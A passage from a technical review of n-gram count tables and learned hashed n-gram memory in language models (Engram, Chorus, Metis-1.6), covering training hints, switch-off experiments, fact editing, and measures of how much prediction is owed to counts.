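Magnusson and colleagues describe two speedrun submissions of this kind and unpublished experiments by Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on Infini-gram. These methods find places in the training data that match the end of the current text and build an input vector from the embeddings of the tokens that come next. They use a sample of fewer than a hundred matches, while COUNT's scores cover every occurrence in its corpus. Sampling loses little precision for common phrases. If a token follows a phrase half the time, 100 samples will typically put its share between 45% and 55%. A phrase that occurs only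 three times has no row in COUNT's table, but the sample can include all three occurrences.

### Learning when to trust a hint

Brunborg's model learns during training how far to rely on its hints. Cross-entropy loss rewards it for getting this right. Suppose a certain kind of hint is correct a share r of the time, and the model gives the hinted token a probability q. Leaving aside how it divides the rest among the other tokens, its average loss is

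−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = r. For hints that are right 90% of the time, training therefore pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9.

The model gains more if it can distinguish good hints from bad ones. Suppose half of the hints are right 90% of the time and the other half 30%. A model that can't distinguish them does best by giving every hinted token a probability of 0.6, and its average loss by this formula is 0.67 nats. A model that gives 0.9 to the good hints and 0.3 to the bad ones has a loss of 0.47 nats. Late fusion with one fixed weight can't make this distinction unless the count probabilities already reflect it. A network that gets the hints at the input can learn to make it from the hints and the surrounding text.

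The length of the match is one of the best clues to how reliable a count is. Brunborg describes long n-gram hints as rare and reliable, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose counts were most accurate where the match was long. A short history such as "University of" has hundreds of continuations, and a longer one that includes the name of a particular department may have only one.

### Does the network get to look up the answers?

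The hints let the model use passages that it has most likely never trained on. Brunborg gives examples from the validation text, including parts of *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and the Book of Revelation, and a NASA explanation of the Van Allen belts. Each occurs between one and five times in the hint corpus. On these passages, a model trained without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 nats, and the record-setting model 0.03 to 0.19. The typical probability of the right token rises from 1–3% to 83–97%, and at that level the system is reproducing the passage from its table.

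One can object that this defeats the purpose of the competition. A loss of 3.28 used to mean that a network had learned a certain amount about English, but a weaker network can reach the same score if part of the validation text is in the lookup table. Even if passages like these made up only 1% of the validation tokens, lowering their loss by 4 nats per token would lower the average loss by 0.04 nats, and the speedrunners have competed for much smaller gains.

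Brunborg replies that most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as a birthday wish or the wording of an advertisement. Neural networks also learn poorly from rare text. Brunborg cites research showing that a model learns little from seeing a fact once and later forgets most of what it learned. If people quote Shakespeare on web pages, a good model of web pages ought to predict the quotation, and a lookup table can do this with little computation. The hints also don't seem to violate the spirit of the contest as the organisers defined it, since in early 2025 *Modded-NanoGPT* had a short list of rules and allowed anything else.

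The reply is a convincing defence of the record, which is for a complete system including its lookup table, but it is less convincing about how well the hints would work on other text. The hint corpus and the validation set both consist of web pages, so they share more phrases than two unrelated texts would. With fixed weights, late fusion lost most of its gain on Wikipedia articles newer than the counts. A similar test of the hints would use new web pages, or remove from the hint corpus every document that shares long passages with the validation set.

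COUNT is better protected against recitation. A passage that occurs five times in Dolma 3 can't create a row, because a history must occur at least 265 times to get one. The model can still benefit from licences and other standard text that recurs thousands of times, but that benefit is largely legitimate.

The other half of the objection, about the amount of text, applies even more to COUNT. The largest 1B run trained on 51 billion tokens, and the counts came from more than 100 times as many. The standard transformer in the comparison had no access to the rest of Dolma 3. Some of the compute savings may therefore come from the additional text rather than from storing counts separately. In practice this hardly matters to someone who already has the corpus, since counting 6 trillion tokens takes far less compute than training on them and every later model can reuse the table.

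It matters more for the question of what the counts add beyond what a network already learns. One could test this by building COUNT's table only from the tokens the network trains on. The late-fusion results suggest that a smaller gain would remain, since counts from the Pile helped even networks trained on the Pile.

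## What do learned n-gram tables contribute, and what is lost without them?

COUNT uses the last few tokens to look up numbers that stay fixed throughout training. A learned n-gram table uses the same kind of lookup, but each row holds a vector that is trained along with the rest of the network. Several large models released in 2026 contain such tables, and they get many more factual questions wrong when researchers switch the tables off. However, similar models trained without a table answer such questions almost as well as models with one, so the tables add less than the switch-off results suggest.

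### From counts to trained vectors

Each occurrence of "leaves at noon" adds 1 to an entry in a count table. If the table is learned instead, each time "leaves at" occurs in the training text, training adjusts its row slightly to lower the loss.

If the logits came directly from the row and nothing else, training would give almost the same result as counting. Training raises the logit of the token that came next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. After "leaves at", these changes cancel out on average only when the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.67 and "six" 0.33, which are their frequencies in the corpus. The hashed n-gram weights that Mikolov and colleagues trained in 2011 came close to this case.

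In the models of 2026, the row enters near the start of the network, and many layers process it before the model predicts the next token. Training can therefore store anything in the row that those layers can use, such as the fact that the last two words form the name of a town. The row doesn't have to resemble a next-token distribution, and a person can't read it as one.

### How Engram finds and uses a row

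The best-known design is DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, published in January. At each position, it does the following:

1. Replace each token's ID with one that it shares with equivalent tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple". This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens, including the current one, as two histories.
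3. Apply eight different hash functions to each history. Each function, or head, has its own table and gives the number of a row in it.
4. Join the 16 vectors from these rows end to end into one memory vector.
5. Multiply the memory vector by a trained matrix, scale the result with a gate, and add it to the running vector.

Cheng and colleagues use "2-gram" and "3-gram" for the histories alone, without the next token, so a row for a 2-gram corresponds to a row of a trigram count table.

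Hashing is necessary because there are far too many possible histories to give each its own row. The ferry corpus shows how it works and what goes wrong. Number its ten tokens alphabetically, from 0 for the full stop to 9 for "train". "Leaves" is then 4 and "at" is 2, which makes "leaves at" number 42. A simple hash function divides this number by the number of rows in the table and uses the remainder as the row. With one table of 11 rows and another of 7, this gives:

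| History | Number | Row in first table | Row in second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves at | 42 | 9 | 0 |
| train stops | 97 | 9 | 6 |
| the ferry | 83 | 6 | 6 |

"Leaves at" and "train stops" collide in the first table, so one vector has to serve both, although a time follows "leaves at" and "at" follows "train stops". The second table separates them, but there "train stops" collides with "the ferry". Two histories share both rows only if their numbers differ by a multiple of 77, and no two histories in this corpus do. Each history therefore gets a different joined vector, even though several histories can share a row in either table. Engram's hash function is more complicated, but its collisions have the same effect.

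The gate limits the damage from collisions and from phrases with several meanings. Engram computes a key k and a value v from the memory vector e, and compares the key with the running vector h:

k = W_K e, v = W_V e

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

The output is α × v. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, d is the width of the running vector, and norm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. Apart from trained scale factors, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. For a width of 2,560, √d is about 51, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A small change in the angle can therefore open or close the gate. By this point h contains information from earlier in the text, so the same row can have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another.

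That is also why the table works best slightly above the input. In a 12-layer test model, a table lowered the loss most at layer 2. At layer 1, the gate has no context to use. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 was slightly better still, lowering the loss from 1.808 nats without a table to 1.768. Removing the gate and no longer merging equivalent tokens were among the changes that raised the loss most.

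### Other models with learned tables

Over-Encoding, a simpler predecessor of Engram, is part of the Over-Tokenized Transformer that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Over-Encoding averages hashed n-gram vectors with the ordinary token embedding at the input and has no gate. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, both methods improved as their tables grew, but Engram gained much more from the same amount of memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues described in early 2026, also adds its n-gram vectors directly.

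Two larger models use gated tables. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, give the layouts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (this is a different group from the one that extracted n-grams from OLMo-7B):

| | Engram-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of history | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Tables per layer | 16 | 24 | 16 |
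| Layers with tables | 2 and 15 | 2 and 15 | 2 |
| Numbers stored in the tables | 5.7 billion | 197 billion | 51 billion |
| Merges equivalent tokens | yes | yes | no |

The tables take up 40% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's stored size and 28% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's. They add little computation, because the model reads only a few rows per token. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the layer uses them. Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to two smaller models in this way, and text generation slowed by at most 2.8%.

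Even at this size, collisions are common. Each of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables has about 16 million rows for 9.8 billion possible two-token histories, or about 600 histories per row. For three-token histories, the figure is about 60 million per row, though almost none of those occur in any text.

### What a table adds at a fixed size

Measuring what an n-gram table contributes requires comparing it with another use of the same parameters. Most large models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks (the experts) and uses only a few for each token. Experts and table rows that aren't used for a given token add parameters but no computation, so a developer can replace some of one with the other.

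Cheng and colleagues found the lowest loss when they moved 20–25% of the unused parameters from experts to the table. They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer, and the other had 55 experts and a table:

| Test | 72 experts | 55 experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (nats) | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
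| PopQA (lesser-known people and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The table helps less on the two fact quizzes than on reasoning, which is surprising for something meant to store facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, with the lookup, the early layers don't have to recognise names and set phrases. They cite earlier work in which a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the tokens of her title. In their own comparison, the vectors at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one. They measured this on the last token of named entities, where a table should help the most, so the model probably doesn't gain seven layers' worth of processing for all text.

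*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests the same trade and reports a less favourable result. It confirms that giving a quarter of the parameters to the table minimises the loss, which fell from 1.202 to 1.197, but the benchmarks showed no clear improvement over a model with experts alone. Merging equivalent tokens didn't reliably help either. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen Team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, while Engram-27B was trained on only about 69, and experts may eventually learn what a table picks up quickly.

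The Qwen Team therefore kept all the experts and added the table on top. Here the benefit is clear, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers:

| Table entries per vocabulary token | Loss | MATH | GSM8K (arithmetic) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no table | 1.585 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 66.9 |
| 20 | 1.553 | 37.4 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| 50 | 1.541 | 37.3 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| 100 | 1.534 | 37.0 | 63.1 | 73.8 |
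| 200 | 1.526 | 35.3 | 63.0 | 74.9 |

The loss falls with every increase in table size. Mathematics scores are highest with the smallest table, while Chinese exam scores keep rising as the table grows. A larger table evidently helps the model predict more tokens correctly but doesn't make it better at working through a problem.

### How much backbone a table replaces

Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, expressed the gain as a model size. Kocur used Chorus, a design by Chung and Du that adds hashed vectors for two- and three-token histories to the input and to the attention layers. The training text was 1.34 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918. For each model with tables, Kocur worked out how large an ordinary transformer would have to be to reach the same loss. The added parts in these runs have about as many parameters as the backbone:

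| Backbone | Equivalent size | Ratio | Backbone parameters replaced per added parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 21M | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 47M | 61M | 1.29 | 0.27 |
| 107M | 129M | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| 204M | 242M | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| 349M | 404M | 1.16 | 0.14 |

A table parameter is thus worth at most a third of a backbone parameter, and less in larger models. Much larger tables reduce loss further, but with steeply diminishing returns. A 47M-parameter backbone with a billion table parameters still had a higher loss than an ordinary 107M-parameter model. The table does save computation. Models with tables trained 3–11% faster than ordinary models with the same loss.

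These ratios are lower than some earlier ones, partly because Kocur searched for the best learning rate for each kind of model. When all models shared one learning rate, the 47M model appeared to gain 0.077 nats from Chorus, but it gained 0.049 when each model used its best rate. The rows for two- and three-token histories contributed about 0.038 nats in both comparisons, so nearly all of the drop came from Chorus's other parts, such as its gates and its table of single tokens. Huang and colleagues reported that a 400M model with Over-Encoding matched the training loss of a 1B model, and Magnusson and colleagues reported large compute savings for COUNT. Both groups used the same training recipe for models with and without tables, so their figures may be too high.

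Kocur's ratios may not hold for the largest models. All the models in the test are small, and most have a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens. At 47M parameters, the gain fell from 0.033 to 0.018 bits per byte when Kocur increased the vocabulary to 64,000, partly because the larger token table left room for fewer n-gram rows. Larger vocabularies also fit more text into each token, which probably leaves less for an n-gram table to add.

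### What happens when the table is switched off

Cheng and colleagues also set Engram's output to zero in a trained model without changing the backbone. Scores on factual questions fell by 56–71%, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, fell by only 7–19%. The drops on other tasks were in between, but Cheng and colleagues put less weight on those because a network that suddenly receives no table vectors may fail for reasons unrelated to what the vectors contained.

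Some of the contrast comes from how the tests work. Most of the reading tests are multiple choice, so a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter or more of the questions right. A model that guesses on TriviaQA gets almost nothing. Even so, the gap is too large for guessing to explain, and later models show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues set every row to zero in two of them:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Points lost | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Points lost |
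|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 12.9 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 14.4 | 75.4 | 9.7 |
| NQ-open (web search questions) | 32.7 | 9.3 | 32.9 | 5.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 89.5 | 8.1 | 88.8 | 4.5 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 70% of its score on PopQA and 17% on TriviaQA, whose questions concern better-known subjects. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

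These losses show how much a trained model depends on its table, which is different from how much the table improved it. While the two train together, the backbone gets little training signal for what the table already provides. Suppose the answer to a question has a probability of 0.2 without the table and 0.95 with it. The size of the gradient on the answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so the backbone gets a gradient of 0.05 instead of 0.8. A backbone trained alone would have received the larger gradient and might have learned the fact. Switching off the table after training removes the fact without giving the backbone a chance to learn it. It also gives every later layer inputs unlike any it saw in training.

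The size of the difference is clear wherever there is a comparable model trained without a table. The scores below are percentages, from TriviaQA for Engram and from Kocur's quiz on facts of the period for Chorus:

| Model | With table | Table set to zero | Trained without table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |
| Chorus 16M | 8.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Chorus 47M | 14.6 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
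| Chorus 107M | 21.1 | 4.5 | 16.1 |
| Chorus 204M | 21.8 | 5.4 | 23.0 |
| Chorus 349M | 24.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 |

Switching off Engram's table lowers its TriviaQA score by about 36 points (assuming the test used the 27B model), but training with extra experts instead of the table lowers it by only 1.9. On Kocur's quiz, all five Chorus models did worse with their n-gram tables set to zero than the ordinary transformer of the same size. The 204M model loses three quarters of its score without the tables, even though they gave it no advantage over the ordinary transformer. The quiz is small, and two copies of the ordinary 107M model differed significantly on it, so the first and last columns are hard to tell apart at most sizes. The drop in the middle column is far larger than this noise.

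DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 36.8-point drop on PopQA is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse the model would be if DeepSeek had trained it without tables. In Engram-27B, the table added only 0.2 points on the same benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 34 times as many table parameters, so its tables probably add more than that, but measuring how much would require a matched model trained without tables.

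### Two models that stopped using their tables

A table can also end up contributing almost nothing. Giulianno Vollmer trained two Metis-1.6 models with hashed tables modelled on Engram (*Think Twice*, 2026). The larger, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters and a table of 1.8 billion, and the smaller, Praxis, has 2.9 billion and a table of 0.6 billion. Vollmer reports that the gates in both models nearly closed during training. After pretraining on 805 billion tokens, the average gate was between 0.0001 and 0.0031, so on average the models added at most about 0.3% of each looked-up vector.

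Deleting the table from the finished Logos model lowered its loss from 1.1844 to 1.1838 nats, a very slight improvement. In Praxis, the loss fell by 0.0016 nats. Vollmer released both models without their tables. Deleting the table still changed the most probable token at 2.35% of positions in Logos. Presumably, at most of these positions, the top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change in the logits could reverse their order.

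Vollmer suggests two reasons. The first two layers of each model are Mamba-2 layers, which contain a small convolution over the last four tokens and may already compute what the tables could provide. The tables also have only about 1.7 million rows each, so common and rare histories often share a row, and closing the gate may have been the easiest way to remove the resulting noise.

Neither reason seems sufficient alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also begins with a layer that contains a short convolution, yet it lost 12.9 points on PopQA without its table. The Qwen Team compared positions for the table and found similar results in models with and without such layers. As for collisions, Kocur's 47M model gained from tables with only about 75,000 rows each, although its vocabulary and training text were also much smaller.

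The gate itself may be a better explanation. Engram compares the running vector with a key that it computes from the retrieved rows, so the gate can close for a row that doesn't fit the context and open for one that does. In Metis-1.6, the formula is

g = σ(h · u / √d + b)

where u and b are trained but are the same for every row. This gate can't distinguish a useful row from a collision. It can only respond to the context, and a strongly negative b closes it everywhere. If the retrieved vectors do more harm than good on average, training will push b down, which is what happened in both models.

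The tables may also have learned too slowly. Vollmer trained them at twice the backbone's learning rate, and Cheng and colleagues used five times. Kocur cites a study in which Hu and colleagues added tables to an existing model, saw no gain at the backbone's rate, and raised the tables' rate to fifty times that. Vollmer also discovered partway through that the intended optimiser had never run, and warns that all conclusions about the design depend on this. For the next version, Metis-1.7, Vollmer plans a table of 50 billion parameters.

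### When the gates open

If the rows store facts, the gates should open where a fact is needed. Cheng and colleagues show examples in which Engram's gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". But the model has eight gates per token, and they chose to show the ones that best matched such patterns.

Chen and colleagues measured the gates of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that, in every layer and every kind of text they tested, the gate tended to be smaller for more frequent histories. For example, in the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The rows that the model reads at "The" came up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and those for "Pianoplayers" came up at most 15 times.

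They also estimated how strongly an error in each looked-up row would affect the model, taking into account the gate and the length of the row's vector. For two-token histories in layer 2, on PopQA questions:

| How often the row came up in the sample | Share of lookups | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1,000 times | 32% | 3.8% |
| never | 14% | 23% |

COUNT's table leaves out rare histories, whereas DeepSeek's model uses its table mainly for rare names. DeepSeek's backbone has seen enough examples of common phrases to learn what comes next, so it hardly uses the table for them. It has seen few examples of rare names, but the table has a row for each that other histories rarely change. This reliance on the table for rare names may develop only with long training. *Let the Gate Decide* mentions a small model trained on 82 million tokens whose gates favoured frequent histories,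 but less so as training went on.

Making the vectors less precise also harms recall of facts about obscure subjects more than facts about popular ones. Storing the tables with about one bit per number lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's PopQA score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

How far the gates open also depends on context. For "a good", a measure of this opening was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A count table would give the same numbers for "a good" in both sentences.

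### Can one edit a fact by changing rows?

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite by editing only its n-gram vectors. To change a person's employer from Lab M to Lab N, for example, their method works like this:

1. Have the model write several versions of the prompt, with different words before the person's name.
2. Find a single change to the looked-up vector at the end of the name that makes the model answer "Lab N" in all versions.
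3. List the rows that the model reads at that point in each version.
4. Divide the change among those rows, keeping changes small for short or frequent histories because unrelated text uses them too.

The last step is a least-squares problem. For one prompt that uses two rows, it chooses changes u₁ and u₂ to minimise

(u₁ + u₂ − b)² + λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂²

where b is the total change needed and each λ is the penalty for changing that row. With a penalty of 0.1 for a rare history and 1 for a common one, the rare row gets 0.83b and the common one 0.08b. Together they supply 92% of the change, and most of it is in a row that few other texts use.

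After 2,000 edits from the CounterFact benchmark, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rephrased prompts that the method hadn't seen. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes belonging to one fact, the model mostly went back to its old answer. Switching off the same number of other changes had no effect, so the model was using the particular rows changed for that fact.

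In this respect the rows behave like facts that one can look up and correct. But they record what follows a sequence of words, and the same fact can come up after many different sequences. Training only the rows for the original wording worked on 99.0% of the edited prompts but only 59.1% of rephrased ones. Even with the full method, about 2% of the rephrased prompts used none of the changed rows, and these prompts accounted for half of the failures. Several facts can also share a row. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred where the model read a row that the edits had changed.

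Editing a count table means changing one readable number, whereas changing a person's employer in LongCat-Flash-Lite takes an optimisation through the whole network, and the resulting vectors have meaning only within that network. As with LARQL's edits to feed-forward layers, a successful edit shows only that the rows can hold a fact. The switch-off tests are better evidence that training stored facts there, but they were run on other models.

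### Do the vectors contain next-token frequencies?

The vectors evidently contain information that a count table doesn't. In CounterFact prompts, the subject typically comes first and the answer several words later. Cai and colleagues change the rows at the subject's last token, so the edit affects a later prediction, and attention has to carry the information there. Similarly, in the *Pianoplayers* question, a question mark follows the title, so next-token counts for the title would favour punctuation. The correct answer is Anthony Burgess, but with compressed tables DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash outputs Ellen Gilchrist.

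The vectors might also contain next-token frequencies. A table lowers the loss on ordinary text, and Kocur found that it helps more on passages that repeat the training text word for word, which would be expected if the rows recorded common continuations. It also helps on passages without this overlap. Both results are also possible if the rows only identify the phrase the network has just read and the backbone supplies the continuation.

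None of these studies compares the vectors with corpus counts. One could train a linear model to predict each history's next-token frequencies from its memory vector, then test it on held-out histories. Repeating this with a table of random vectors would show how much of the fit comes from hashing alone, since histories that share rows get similar vectors whether or not training has stored anything in them. A good fit would show that the frequencies can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the model uses them. Testing that would require removing the part of each vector that predicts the frequencies, keeping the rest, and seeing which predictions change.

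## How can the share of predictions owed to counts be measured?

The "share" of predictions owed to counts can mean how closely a network's predictions resemble those of a count table, which one can measure for any network, or how much a count component contributes to a model that has one. Measuring different things can give very different figures. For example, switching off Engram's table lowered its TriviaQA score by about 36 points, whereas a similar model trained without a table scored only 1.9 points lower than the intact Engram.

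### Measures of resemblance

Write p for the network's next-token distribution, q for the count table's, and T for the number of positions in the test text. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both rank the same token first:

A = (1/T) Σ_t 1[top(p_t) = top(q_t)]

The term after the sum is 1 if the top tokens match and 0 if they don't. Count tables often produce ties, as after "ferry leaves at", where "noon" and "six" both have probability 0.5. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, divides the number of top tokens the two predictors share by the number that are top tokens for at least one of them, so a network that favours "noon" scores 1/2 here.

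This measure's weakness is that it ignores probabilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that divide their probability 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.51 to 0.49. The measure counts them as disagreeing, although their predictions are almost identical.

Total variation distance uses the whole distribution:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_w |p(w) − q(w)|

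Total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that after "leaves at", a network gives "noon" a probability of 0.5, "six" 0.3, and each of the other eight tokens 0.025. The ferry counts give "noon" 0.67 and "six" 0.33, so the distance is ½ × (0.17 + 0.03 + 0.20) = 0.20 and the overlap is 0.80. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. According to *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the acceptance rate is 1 − TV, which equals the overlap. The network would therefore accept a next token drawn from the ferry counts 80% of the time.

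Half the distance in this example comes from the eight tokens that never follow "leaves at" in the corpus. Total variation therefore penalizes a table for missing continuations even when its main candidates are right. Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, would be infinite here because the counts assign zero probability to some of the network's candidates.

Top-token disagreement and total variation are often close in practice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions with a different top token was typically 1.05 times the total variation distance. Nguyen's comparison of a transformer with a backoff table gives a similar ratio, with 43.3% disagreement and a distance of 0.466. The two measures are not guaranteed to be close, however, because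 the known mathematical bound allows several times more disagreement than Felicio found.

Variance explained compares log-probabilities. For each word in a test text, let y be the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual word. A regression estimates y from the log-probability that the counts gave to the same word. With ŷ for the estimate and ȳ for the average of y,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

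Suppose y is −1, −2, −4 and −5 for four words, and the regression estimates −1.5, −1.5, −4.5 and −4.5. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared deviations of y from its mean add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The regression fits a slope and a constant, so R² can be high even when the network's probabilities differ greatly from those based on counts. If the network's log-probability were always half the log-probability from the counts, R² would be 1, even though a word with a probability of 0.01 in the count table would have a probability of 0.1 in the network.

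R² also depends on which words are in the test. A text with both very common and very rare words gives word frequency more variation to explain. *Diversity and its causes* recounts how the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about heritability, that how variation divides between genes and environment depends on the population sampled. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, took their test words from sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which leaves out most names. They estimated y from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the word's similarity in meaning to its context. These predictors are correlated, so part of the variance they explain can't be attributed to any one of them alone.

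Loss share is the part of a network's improvement over single-token frequencies that an n-gram model also achieves:

loss share = (L_single − L_n-gram) / (L_single − L_network)

Suppose a model that uses only single-token frequencies has a loss of 7.0 nats, an n-gram model 4.5 and the network 3.0. Compared with the single-token model, the network lowers the loss by 4.0 nats and the n-gram model lowers it by 2.5, so the n-gram model achieves 62.5% of the network's reduction.

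This percentage depends on the starting point. Measured from uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats, the n-gram model's improvement is 81% of the network's. The two models may also improve on different tokens. Suppose the n-gram model's loss is 2.0 and the network's is 5.9 at half of the positions, and 7.0 and 0.1 respectively at the other half. The averages are still 4.5 and 3.0, so the loss share is still 62.5%, but the n-gram model gains nothing at the positions where the network gains most.

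### Measures of contribution

In late fusion by averaging, the count component's responsibility for a token w is the part of the token's final probability that comes from the counts:

r(w) = λ q(w) / (λ q(w) + (1 − λ) p(w))

Suppose the counts have a weight of 0.3 and give "noon" a probability of 0.8, while the network gives it 0.2. The counts supply 0.24 of the final 0.38, so their responsibility is 63%. This is also the probability that a sampled "noon" came from the counts.

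Responsibility is misleading when the predictions overlap. If the network also gave "noon" a probability of 0.8, the counts' responsibility would be 30%, although removing them wouldn't change the word's probability. In Neubig and Dyer's hybrid, a network sets the weights at each position, so a high responsibility also reflects the weight it gave the counts there. The measure doesn't apply to added logits or early fusion, where the final probability isn't a sum of two parts.

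The flip rate is the share of positions at which the first choice changes when one removes the count component:

F = (1/T) Σ_t 1[top(with counts) ≠ top(without counts)]

In the same example, suppose the network gives "six" 0.45 and the counts give it 0.1. The mixture gives "noon" 0.38 and "six" 0.345, so removing the counts changes the first choice from "noon" to "six". If the network gave "six" 0.55 instead, "six" would come first with or without the counts, even though the counts nearly doubled the probability of "noon".

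A flip can also make a prediction worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy had changed many answers, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. Low flip rates may be mostly noise. In Felicio's models, which compute with 16-bit numbers, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions. Removing the table from Metis-1.6 Logos changed its first choice at 2.35% of positions, which is not far above that.

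The change in loss does distinguish better predictions from worse ones:

ΔL = L(without counts) − L(with counts)

If the next token is "noon", removing the counts lowers its probability from 0.38 to 0.20 and raises the loss by 0.64 nats. Averaged over a text, ΔL can be close to zero because the counts lower the loss at some positions and raise it at others. ΔL also depends, as with Engram, on whether one switches off the table in a finished model or trains a matched model without it.

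### The order of removal

Suppose that combining the n-gram model and the network from the loss-share example lowers the loss to 2.8 nats, a total improvement of 4.2 over single-token frequencies. How much of it the counts get depends on which component one adds first:

| Added first | Counts' part | Network's part | Counts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Network | 0.2 | 4.0 | 5% |
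| Average of both orders | 1.35 | 2.85 | 32% |

The same problem arises in financial forecasting, when analysts replace an old forecast's inputs one at a time to explain why a new forecast differs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the order of replacement can significantly change how much of the difference is assigned to each input.

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. For k components, the value of component i is

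φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S runs over all sets of components other than i, and v(S) is the improvement achieved by the components in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions that only this average meets. The values must add up to the total. Components that contribute equally to every set must get equal values, and those that contribute nothing must get zero. If v is the sum of two quantities, each component's value must be the sum of its values for those two quantities.

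The equal treatment of components is a convention. In the example, either the counts or the network can supply the same 2.3 nats, and the Shapley value gives each of them half. Nothing in the model makes this more correct than assigning all 2.3 nats to the network. The table's share also depends on how the network is divided into components. If two parts of a network and a count table could each supply the same improvement alone, the table would get a third of it, or half if the network were treated as a single component.

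Credit is also hard to divide between components that work only together. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input equals 1 and has an average of 0. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, although a small change in X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of the same change in X₁. Engram's output is also a product, of the gate and a vector from the table, so closing the gate and emptying the table have the same effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that Shapley values don't match what people expect from an explanation, except in narrow settings.

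The formula also needs a value for every combination of components. If the network and count table were trained separately, one can run each alone. If they were trained together, "the backbone alone" could mean either the same model with an empty table or a new model trained without one, and the choice changes the shares.

### The common-target objection

The main objection to measures of resemblance is that two predictors will agree on easy tokens however they work. After "on the other", almost any competent predictor ranks "hand" first. If a network and an n-gram table agree on 60% of tokens, the reason may only be that about 60% of tokens are easy enough for both to predict.

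Similar output is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same sorted list, but by different steps.

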